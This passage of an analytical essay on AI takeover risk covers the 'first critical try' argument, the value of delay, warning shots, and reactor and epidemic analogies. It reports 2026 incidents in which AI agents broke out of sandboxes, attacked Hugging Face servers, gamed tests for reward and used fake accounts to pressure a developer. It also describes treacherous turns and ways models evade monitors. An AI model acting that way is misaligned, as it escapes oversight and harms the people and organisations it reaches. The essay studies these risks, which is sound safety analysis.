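| 1 | 10 | −2 | 12 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

The rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the leader now makes thirty months of ordinary progress in that time. If ordinary progress doubles capability every six months, the leader goes from 1.4 times as capable as its rival to 32 times as capable. The gap would be smaller if the leader sped up gradually or the rival could copy or steal its methods, and larger if both companies kept accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if everyone follows the same path.

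A lead of a few months is realistic. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025, the leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. By the same arithmetic, that gap could grow to more than five years of ordinary progress. These comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best systems for its own research could be further ahead than outsiders realised.

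Even a very large lead in AI may not be decisive, because the leader still has to turn better software into power over people who have soldiers, money and the law on their side. Forethought suggests that a small group might use AI to design new weapons or take control of an army's existing robots. The group might not need to be stronger than the whole state. Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening.

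Once in power, the group might be impossible to remove. Today's dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, but a ruler with AI soldiers and AI workers would not need them. AI supporters could also stay loyal for longer than people do. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with religions and constitutions, which have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their central texts unchanged. A rival country that feared permanent defeat might attack before the lead became decisive, which Chan and colleagues count as a separate danger.

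### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that the usual methods of engineering, which keep most bridges from falling down, will not prevent these permanent failures. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people would have to make powerful AI safe "on the first critical try". He did not think the problem would be impossible if people had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

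The argument has three steps.

1. Developers can safely test their methods only on AI systems that are too weak to take over. If a stronger system failed the test, the failure could itself be the takeover.
2. A system strong enough to take over differs from the tested ones in ways that matter, above all because it has a real opportunity to seize power.
3. If the methods fail on that system, nobody gets a second attempt.

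The methods must therefore work the first time, in conditions where nobody has tested them. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the second step with a co-worker called Bob. To find out whether Bob would make a trustworthy dictator, people might first make him mock dictator of their town. But Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

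Developers could test a weak AI by tricking it into thinking it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only systems weak enough to fall for the trick. A more capable system that had built its own escape route would understand in detail that the route was real. Developers might instead learn to read a system's internal activity and predict what it would do with real power. But that prediction would rely on a theory of how AI minds change as they become more capable, and the critical try would be the first full test of that theory.

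Yudkowsky uses another spacecraft to show how a careful team can fail in this position. NASA's Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Fuel vapours most likely leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood its spacecraft.

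But engineers sometimes succeed the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. They practised under conditions similar enough to the real ones to be confident that it would work. He also calls a sip from a new bottle of water a critical try, because nobody could learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. People drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try is therefore alarming only if there is a substantial chance of failure, and the third premise doesn't include an estimate of that chance.

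### How far lessons carry over

Christiano agrees that people have to get the first critical try right. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he rejects the further claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Yudkowsky says he never made this claim. The two still disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will apply to strong ones. Christiano expects much of it to apply, because developers can keep training and correcting their systems as capability gradually rises, rather than jumping from weak AI to superintelligence.

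An alignment researcher takes a similar view in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. In the discussion that followed, the researcher extended the story of Bob to many generations of Bobs, who would start as interns and become managers, then perhaps real mayors and governors, long before anyone made them dictators. For a takeover to come as a surprise, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at other tasks. The researcher thinks people are much more likely to see a series of growing failures, although they might explain those failures away.

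Yudkowsky replied that gradual progress does not remove the gap between failures that people can learn from and failures that kill the people who would have learned. Another participant described how the warnings might stop too early. Systems might be able to hide their intentions reliably at a much lower level of capability than they would need to take over, and people would see nothing wrong between those two levels.

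Lessons carry over only if faults stay visible until systems are close to the dangerous level and each system resembles the ones people have studied. In a fast transition, resembling the previous generation is not enough, because people may not have studied that generation yet. Suppose capability doubles with each generation and developers need six months to understand and correct a failure. If a new generation arrives every six months, they can apply the correction to the next one. If a new generation arrives every month, they apply it six generations later, to a system 64 times as capable as the one they studied.

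### Factories, allies and time

A superhuman AI in a data centre would still depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. If it killed the people who run the power stations before robots could replace them, its computers would soon lose power. Chan and colleagues add that even very capable AI may not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need new supply chains. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people will have to help build the first capable robots, so rapid industrial growth would begin fairly gradually.

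This dependence protects people only if AI systems cannot get around it quickly and if people use the extra time to regain control. AI systems might take over existing weapons and machines, or recruit human allies, as conquerors have often done. People might also build the robots and hand over control themselves, for profit or for fear of falling behind. Christiano thinks it very unlikely that a single failure would suddenly doom everyone, but he guesses that AI would go from working only in research to controlling everything, with killer robots everywhere, in less than a year.

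### Rivals and backups

Christiano also expects that by the time one AI system could decisively overpower humanity, other advanced systems will already exist. He thinks those earlier systems will either have killed people by less exotic means or have made human research and development far more advanced. Better research could give people better defences. Others hope that several superintelligences would police one another. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this plan would also have to work on the first try. Yudkowsky adds that the systems might do better by making a deal that left humanity out. He compares safeguards to the wings of an aeroplane, which do not abolish gravity. But wings keep aeroplanes in the air, and a safeguard can greatly reduce a danger without removing its cause.

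Rivals are a useful check on a company only if they are strong enough to matter. A company 1.4 times as capable as its competitor may have to take that competitor seriously, but a company 32 times as capable may not. The AI systems that guard against a takeover must also not share faults. Suppose three guards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a thousand cases. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that they share a flaw that disables all of them, the chance that all three fail rises to about 5 per cent. Guards from the same company are especially likely to share a flaw, because they may have inherited it from the same earlier model.

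Backups must also be independent. An older model on a disconnected computer is useful only if people know it is sound and can still run it. A hospital can go back to working without AI only if its staff have kept in practice.

### The value of keeping options open

People have a reason to delay a decision that may be permanent if they expect to learn more. Economists worked out this reason in the 1970s while studying whether to develop a wild area that nobody could later restore. The best-known treatment is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974).

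Suppose a government can dam a valley now or decide later. The dam would be worth £10 million in each of two periods. The untouched valley is worth £8 million in the first period and either £2 million or £16 million in the second, with equal probability, depending on how much people come to value it. Its average value in the second period is £9 million, so the dam looks better in both periods.

But if the government waits, it will find out what the valley is worth before it has to decide. It can build the dam if the valley is worth £2 million and keep the valley if it is worth £16 million. The second period is then worth either £10 million or £16 million, an average of £13 million.

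| Choice | First period (£m) | Second period, on average (£m) | Total (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Wait, learn the valley's value, then decide | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Build now, if removing the dam later were free and restored the valley | 10 | 13 | 23 |

Waiting is best if the dam is permanent, but building at once would be best if the government could undo it. The £3 million difference between waiting with and without learning is what economists call the quasi-option value. It exists even if the government isn't especially cautious, since the calculation uses simple averages.

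But waiting is not always right. It is better here because the £3 million the government gains by learning exceeds the £2 million it loses in the first period. If the region badly needed electricity and the dam were worth £12 million in the first period, building now would be worth £22 million in total and would beat waiting. The case for waiting also depends on learning something in the meantime. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. During a pause, safety researchers can learn a good deal from existing AI models, but less about any problems that appear only in stronger systems.

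Delay can also do permanent harm. The OECD points out that both the costs of a decision and the loss of the benefits it gives up can be irreversible. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so a delay could lead to deaths that those cures would have prevented. A pause by a careful developer might also let a careless one gain a decisive lead.

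Suppose a year's delay would reduce the chance of an irreversible failure from 6 per cent to 4 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile if the failure would be more than fifty times as bad as the losses from waiting. Most people would consider human extinction far worse than that. But if the delay let a less careful developer take the lead and the chance of failure rose to 7 per cent, waiting would make matters worse, however bad the failure would be.

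## Whether smaller failures would give warning first

The argument's fourth premise is that smaller failures will not teach the needed lessons in time. If this is false, people could lose control of several AI systems too weak to do permanent damage, study what went wrong, and have safeguards ready before a stronger system arrived, however fast progress was by then.

A warning shot has to meet six conditions to be useful. People have to notice it, understand its cause and survive it still able to fix the problem. It has to resemble the later danger closely enough for the lessons to apply. It has to come early enough to leave time for a fix, and people have to use that time. The first Comet crash met most of these conditions, but the airline made its repairs before anyone understood the cause.

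If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, a single accident would have only about a one in four chance of being a useful warning. With five accidents, the chance that at least one was useful would be 78 per cent. Real accidents are correlated, because an organisation that ignores one is likely to ignore the next. Even so, more accidents make a useful warning more likely, and a fast transition leaves time for fewer of them.

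### Smoke without a fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that no event would persuade everybody that AI with general human-level ability was near. He started from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups of three, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

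Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so people stay calm while they watch how others react, and see only other people staying calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody feels foolish about leaving.

He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that people would generally accept as an alarm. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People can also explain away each milestone. After a computer won at chess, they could reasonably conclude that chess needed less intelligence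 than they had thought.

One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that somebody rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need twenty more rolls on average, even immediately before the last roll. A forecast can likewise stay at "decades away" until just before the event, so it offers little reassurance.

Another reader objected that people obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them. On this view, people could create an alarm for AI by choosing a sign in advance and rehearsing their response to it. Companies have tried something similar with their capability thresholds, but whether a model has crossed one can be as debatable as whether smoke means fire, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models showed.

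The essay is also about when powerful AI will arrive, a separate question from whether accidents will reveal its dangers. The online explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI trying to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. A typical fire alarm would be an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, if people had agreed beforehand that this meant general human-level reasoning was close. A break-out could lead governments to act even if experts still disagreed by decades about when powerful AI would arrive.

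The fear of looking foolish had weakened by September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their warning. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that the signs might become blatant very soon before the end and that people would still disagree then. His prediction is hard to test because it is compatible with both silence and open alarm.

### Good behaviour and missing steps

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave a reason why AI's safety record might be at its best just before a disaster. A misaligned system could behave well while people were still able to retrain it, then turn on them once it was strong enough to win, which he called a "treacherous turn". He imagined years in which each smarter generation of machines caused fewer accidents, until people concluded that smarter AI was safer AI.

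This requires a system that has lasting goals of its own and plans around them, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces one. Systems might also go through a stage of trying to deceive people and doing it badly. But an episode from 2026 shows that an improving record can be hard to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran 43 tests of how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 model could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes nine runs in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

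Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Developers may have learned from the failure and trained the newer models better. Or the newer models may have recognised more often that they were being tested, in which case the failure may only have become harder to see.

The record might also have gaps because, as Ord warned, big steps between models would skip the systems of intermediate power from which people could learn. Suppose AI can cause a serious but survivable accident once it is ten times as capable as today's, and an irreversible one at a hundred times. If every release doubles capability, three releases fall between those points, at 16, 32 and 64 times today's level. If a company instead goes straight from 8 times today's level to 120 times, no release falls in that range.

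An AI company's staff can test unfinished versions of a model throughout training, so they may see gradual change where the public sees a large jump between releases. Outsiders learn of these tests only if the company tells them or something goes badly wrong. Even staff cannot count on smooth progress from one version to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

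### Disputes that may stay open

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks people will still be arguing when it is too late to change course. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and expects the actions of the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. He offers the number as a rough estimate that reflects several unresolved basic disputes about AI. He does not expect anyone to resolve them in time, so he wants to pause development now.

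In the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving doubts that more experience will settle such disputes, as it normally would, because he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. Before the shift, human reviewers can generally judge a model's output and correct it, but afterward the feedback used to train each new model comes increasingly from other models. Success before the shift is therefore weak evidence about what happens after it, and people may no longer be able to judge the direct evidence by the time it arrives.

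In the same interview, on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that one company would find it hard to slow down alone, but that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful about learning gradually. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The article also reports that fewer people now think alignment has to be right on the first try. Companies have released many models, each somewhat stronger than the last, and researchers have been able to fail and try again.

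Leike's evidence comes from the stage at which people can still check the work, so it does not refute Irving. But open disputes alone do not establish Irving's conclusion. Governments often act while experts disagree, and an accident can persuade people whom no argument would have convinced. There were enough AI accidents in 2026 to see whether they have this effect.

### The accidents of 2026

The earliest known case went unnoticed for more than six months. In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real organisation's systems during a security test, because a configuration error had left the test connected to the internet. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three similar incidents, but missed the January one. After discovering it, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's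 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Staff at OpenAI saw early signs. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using a makeshift message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI discovered what was happening on 20 July and shut the agents down. By then, hundreds of them had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, running their own code on 41 of its servers and copying private code.

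OpenAI admitted responsibility within two days, as Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. In August it published a technical report and acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its investigators also found part of the cause. The agents were apparently trying to complete their tests, and training had sometimes rewarded them for succeeding by unintended methods. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had never released, so the public learned of it only because it had attacked a target outside the company.

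OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks from late July, but announced this only on 18 August. By then some of the work had resumed, while the largest planned training run remained on hold, according to a Chinese news report (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). OpenAI also introduced new monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it watches. It called the attack a "warning shot" to the world, according to an August headline (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*).

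On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed. In a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) urged readers to take the warning seriously but not to let it entrench American companies or worsen the rivalry with China.

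On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past the improved controls and sent queries to a public chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and abandoned the training run in which the incident happened. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange that same weekend.

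In October OpenAI said it would no longer give frontier models internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). Governments were slower. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

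### How long the responses took

The table counts from 20 July, when OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days since 20 July | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI's first pause, for two weeks | 11 at most | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 28 July | Employees' letter | 8 | Nobody |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its new monitoring | 29 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
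| September | Amodei's call for slower progress | 43 to 72 | Nobody |
| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause, until 1 October | 62, but the same day as the second escape | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 23 October | News that OpenAI will end internet access in frontier training | 95 | OpenAI, by its own choice |
| 9 November | Paris Call | 112 | Its signatories, by a promise without deadlines or common risk limits |
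| 23 November | UN appeal | 126 | Nobody |

The dates do not prove that the attack caused every later step. Organisers had probably been working on the letter and the Paris Call for some time, and Amodei was concerned about much more than one incident.

None of these measures was a law. The attorney general of Alabama sent OpenAI a legally binding subpoena in the week of 24 August, but a subpoena can only make a company hand over information. If effective computing doubles every 3.7 months, as Lermen estimates, it doubled once between the attack and the Paris Call, and will have grown about twentyfold by November 2027, when Guterres wants the framework to be ready.

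### Warnings heeded and warnings outgrown

On a favourable reading, trial and error worked much as it had with the Comet. The first repair was inadequate and a second accident exposed the weakness, but that accident was less serious and people caught it much sooner. In the summer, 23 days passed between the monitoring alert and the shutdown. In September, the alert reached human reviewers within about 18 minutes. The lessons also spread beyond OpenAI. The UK institute stopped routinely giving models internet access in its hacking tests, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from products to security and reliability. The pauses were short, but that is not a problem in itself, because a pause needs to last only as long as the repair.

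But staff had seen the signs in May and June and let the tests continue, changing their minds only after an attack on another company. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than four weeks. Its competitors were free to carry on during that time, and OpenAI alone decided when each pause should end. Some of the commenters whom 刘 quotes asked what evidence outsiders would see that the repairs were complete. Others suspected that a company could use a "safety pause" to explain away a disappointing training run. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework just as a new model approached the critical threshold for hacking ability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The revision may have improved the rules, but a framework does little to constrain a company that can change a threshold when its model is about to reach it.

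Repeated warnings can also become easier to ignore. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which had caused no known harm. A company can learn a great deal from so many cases, but it can also get used to them and may then mistake a serious incident for a routine one.

A review of Anthropic's safety claims helps explain why the accidents of 2026 were survivable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called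 the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on the company's risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

If they are right, the main protection in 2026 was the models' limited capability, which an intelligence explosion would remove. A year of small accidents shows where some safeguards failed while the models were still too weak to do much worse, but it is not evidence that the safeguards would hold against a more capable model.

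The fourth premise is therefore false if it means that no warning will come. People noticed several accidents in 2026, survived them easily and understood at least some of the causes. The premise is more plausible if it means that the response to warnings will come too late. Companies repaired particular faults within weeks, but after four months none of the responses in the table legally limited how fast anyone could develop AI. This pace may be fast enough if the transition is several years away, since lawmakers could build on plans such as Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations. It would be far too slow if the transition began in the next few months.

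The lessons also apply to some dangers better than others. OpenAI's agents seem to have overstepped their limits to pass tests, and they left plenty of evidence behind. Containing such agents is good practice for containing stronger ones, but it is much less useful preparation for a system that behaves well because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Companies' disclosures in 2026 did not establish whether any of their models was doing that.

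## Comparisons with reactors, epidemics and automated markets

Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so some of the evidence about whether people could keep up with one has to come from other fast processes. Ord took the term "generation time" from the study of populations, diseases and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time from one birth, infection or fission to the ones it causes. Chain reactions, epidemics and automated trading have all moved faster than the people responsible for controlling them could respond. Investigators later reconstructed the events, sometimes to the second, so these cases show how long people took to respond and what stopped the process.

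### How a few late neutrons make reactors controllable

When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases 2.43 neutrons on average. Some escape or are absorbed by other materials, and others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, runs at a steady power if k is 1, and grows if k is above 1.

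How fast it grows also depends on the generation time. When k is only slightly above 1, the time in which the power rises by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant e) is

growth period = generation time ÷ (k − 1)

If k is 1.001, this takes a thousand generations. In a typical water-cooled reactor, a "prompt" neutron, released at the moment of fission, takes roughly a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next fission. A thousand generations would last a tenth of a second, and after one second the power would be 22,000 times as high. A reaction with a fixed generation time can never reach a mathematical singularity, by Ord's theorem, but the power would still rise too fast for the operators to respond.

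Fortunately, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons come late. Fragments of the split nuclei emit them while decaying, on average about 13 seconds after the fission. The average generation time is therefore

(0.9935 × 0.0001) + (0.0065 × 13) ≈ 0.085 seconds

| Neutrons included | Generation time | Growth period at k = 1.001 | Growth in one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt neutrons alone | 0.0001 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 22,000-fold |
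| Prompt and delayed neutrons | 0.085 seconds | 85 seconds | About 1 per cent |

The 85-second figure is approximate, because some delayed neutrons arrive in less than a second and others after more than a minute. A fuller calculation gives a little under a minute. Either way, the delayed neutrons slow the reaction enough for an operator to adjust it by hand. Nobody could control it without them, even though fewer than one neutron in 150 is delayed.

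The late neutrons slow the reaction only while it depends on them. At k = 1.001, the prompt neutrons alone would give a k of about 0.995, so the chain would die out without the late ones. Once k passes about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons can keep the reaction going by themselves, a condition called prompt criticality. At k = 1.0075, the growth period is back to about a tenth of a second, down from about a minute at k = 1.001, although k has risen by less than 1 per cent.

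AI research has slow steps too, such as long training runs and decisions that only people can make. If the comparison holds, a slow step restrains the whole loop only when there is no way around it. For example, Gould and Bostock estimated that a compulsory wait before using each new model would have little effect, because researchers could keep using an older one. Work that only people can do is harder to avoid, but that restraint could disappear abruptly once AI learned the last few of these tasks.

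### The first reactor and the shutdown at Chernobyl

Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on 2 December 1942, under the stands of a football stadium at the University of Chicago. It was a stack of graphite blocks and uranium. Rods covered in cadmium absorbed neutrons to hold the reaction down. Other physicists had discovered delayed neutrons in 1939, so Fermi knew that the power would rise slowly as long as k stayed very close to 1. His team had measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted how large it had to be to sustain a reaction.

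On the day of the experiment, a physicist pulled out the last rod a little at a time while Fermi compared each reading with his slide-rule prediction. Late in the morning an automatic safety rod dropped in because the team had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. In the afternoon k reached about 1.0006. The power doubled roughly every two minutes until Fermi ordered a shutdown at about half a watt. One colleague had stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding up an emergency rod, and three others had waited above the pile to pour cadmium solution over it.

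The axe would have been useless against a reaction that grew 22,000-fold in a second. The team's main protection was knowing how far it could safely pull the rod. The team could work this out beforehand because neutrons behave the same way in a pile slightly too small as in one just large enough. Fermi's success supports Christiano's side of the dispute with Yudkowsky only if AI systems behave as consistently as neutrons do.

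Operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine lost the margin that Fermi had kept. On the night of 26 April 1986 they were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They had pulled out most of the control rods to keep the reactor running at low power. The reactor's design made it unstable in this state, because more steam in the cooling water strengthened the reaction, which made more steam.

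At 1.23 a.m. the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button. Graphite sections at the ends of the control rods pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there before the absorbing sections arrived. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go all the way in, but within seconds the power had risen far above the reactor's maximum, and explosions destroyed the reactor. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and the authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people that year. Engineers had noticed the fault in the rods at a similar reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it.

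In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use Chernobyl to explain why they think making superintelligence safe is such a hard engineering problem. Changes in a reactor amplify themselves, and the margin between useful power and disaster is narrow. Once that margin is lost, events move too fast for operators to react. Complications such as the graphite sections can also make a plan that looks sound fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would pose the same difficulties, and that the people building it understand their machines much less well than nuclear engineers understand reactors.

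The last part of this argument is the strongest. Physicists know the share of delayed neutrons in uranium-235 well enough to design around it. For AI, nobody yet knows whether the returns to research effort are high enough for progress to accelerate, or has a figure for the point at which humans would lose control. But the reactor comparison also shows people learning from a catastrophe. After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same type to be more stable and shut down faster, and the last one at Chernobyl ran until 2000.

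### One week in March 2020

Epidemics grow more slowly than chain reactions, but governments can still fall behind them. Their counterpart to k is the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. England's first death from COVID-19 came on 5 March 2020, and the national lockdown began eighteen days later, on 23 March. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021) estimated what would have happened if the lockdown had begun a week earlier or later.

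The researchers built a model that moves simulated people of different ages through infection, illness, hospital and recovery or death, with care homes treated separately. They fitted it to each of England's seven health regions using records of deaths, hospital patients, virus tests and antibodies in blood donors. They estimated that the reproduction number was 2.8 at the start of the epidemic and 0.68 in the middle of the lockdown. They then changed the date of the lockdown in the model and reran the simulation.

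| Start of lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March, as happened | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A week's delay would have done much more harm where the epidemic had started later, increasing deaths by 248 per cent in the North East and Yorkshire, compared with 117 per cent in London. These regional figures are very uncertain. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* uses almost the same national estimate, about 23,000 fewer deaths if the lockdown had started a week sooner. The inquiry's chair called the response "too little too late" (Ireland, 2025, *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*).

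A separate model, in *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, shifted both the lockdown and the social distancing advice that preceded it. Acting one week sooner reduced confirmed cases by 74 per cent, and acting two weeks sooner reduced them by 93 per cent. Each week gained divides cases by about 3.9, as it would under simple exponential growth with infections doubling every 3.6 days. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain, states that if growth is steady at first, moving the whole response by one doubling time changes infections and deaths by a factor of two.

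At that speed, infections would have grown 32-fold in the eighteen days between England's first death and the lockdown if nothing had slowed them. Officials were even further behind than that, because people who die of COVID-19 have usually caught it weeks before. Infections had doubled several times during the detection stage of the response alone.

The models assume that people would have obeyed an earlier lockdown just as well, although fewer would have seen anyone fall ill. Some people would also have stayed at home without an order, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of the law. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of a similar American model, criticized the model for not distinguishing between different measures and added that the results applied mainly to crowded cities.

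Observed differences between places suggest a smaller effect. *Timing of social distancing policies and COVID-19 mortality* compared American counties and found that acting one day sooner lowered the death rate by about 2 per cent. If that effect accumulates daily, acting a week sooner would prevent roughly 11 to 15 per cent of deaths, far less than half. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) calls the inquiry's estimate "simply not credible" and cites a review in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by little more than 3 per cent on average. That average covers lockdowns that began at many different times, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a week during the fastest growth. Even five years later, with far better records than anyone is likely to have during an intelligence explosion, people still disagree several-fold about how many deaths locking down a week sooner would have prevented.

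England was slow to act again when infections rose after the first wave, even though it now knew the danger. Knock and colleagues estimate that the reproduction number was back above 1 in every region by mid-August. The government limited gatherings to six people on 14 September, introduced regional restrictions a month later and began a second national lockdown on 5 November. Infections were growing more slowly than in March, but ministers also had tests, models and recent experience.

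The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* argues that restrictions introduced before 16 March might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. But Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come sooner. People who escaped infection in the spring could still have caught the virus later.

An important difference from AI is that an epidemic runs short of people to infect. During the second lockdown the reproduction number was 0.88, but without the immunity left by the first wave it would have been about 1.05, and infections would have kept rising. Doctors also learned during the epidemic. The share of infected people who died fell from 1.00 to 0.79 per cent during the first wave, probably because treatment improved and hospitals became less crowded. People could also slow the virus by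 keeping apart before there was a vaccine. Switching off computers might be a similarly crude remedy for AI, but people would have to find and reach the computers first, whereas keeping apart works even when some infected people have not been found.

### A five-second pause

In financial markets, programs can trade much faster than any person can follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are electronically traded contracts on the future level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company's program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records of every trade to study what followed.

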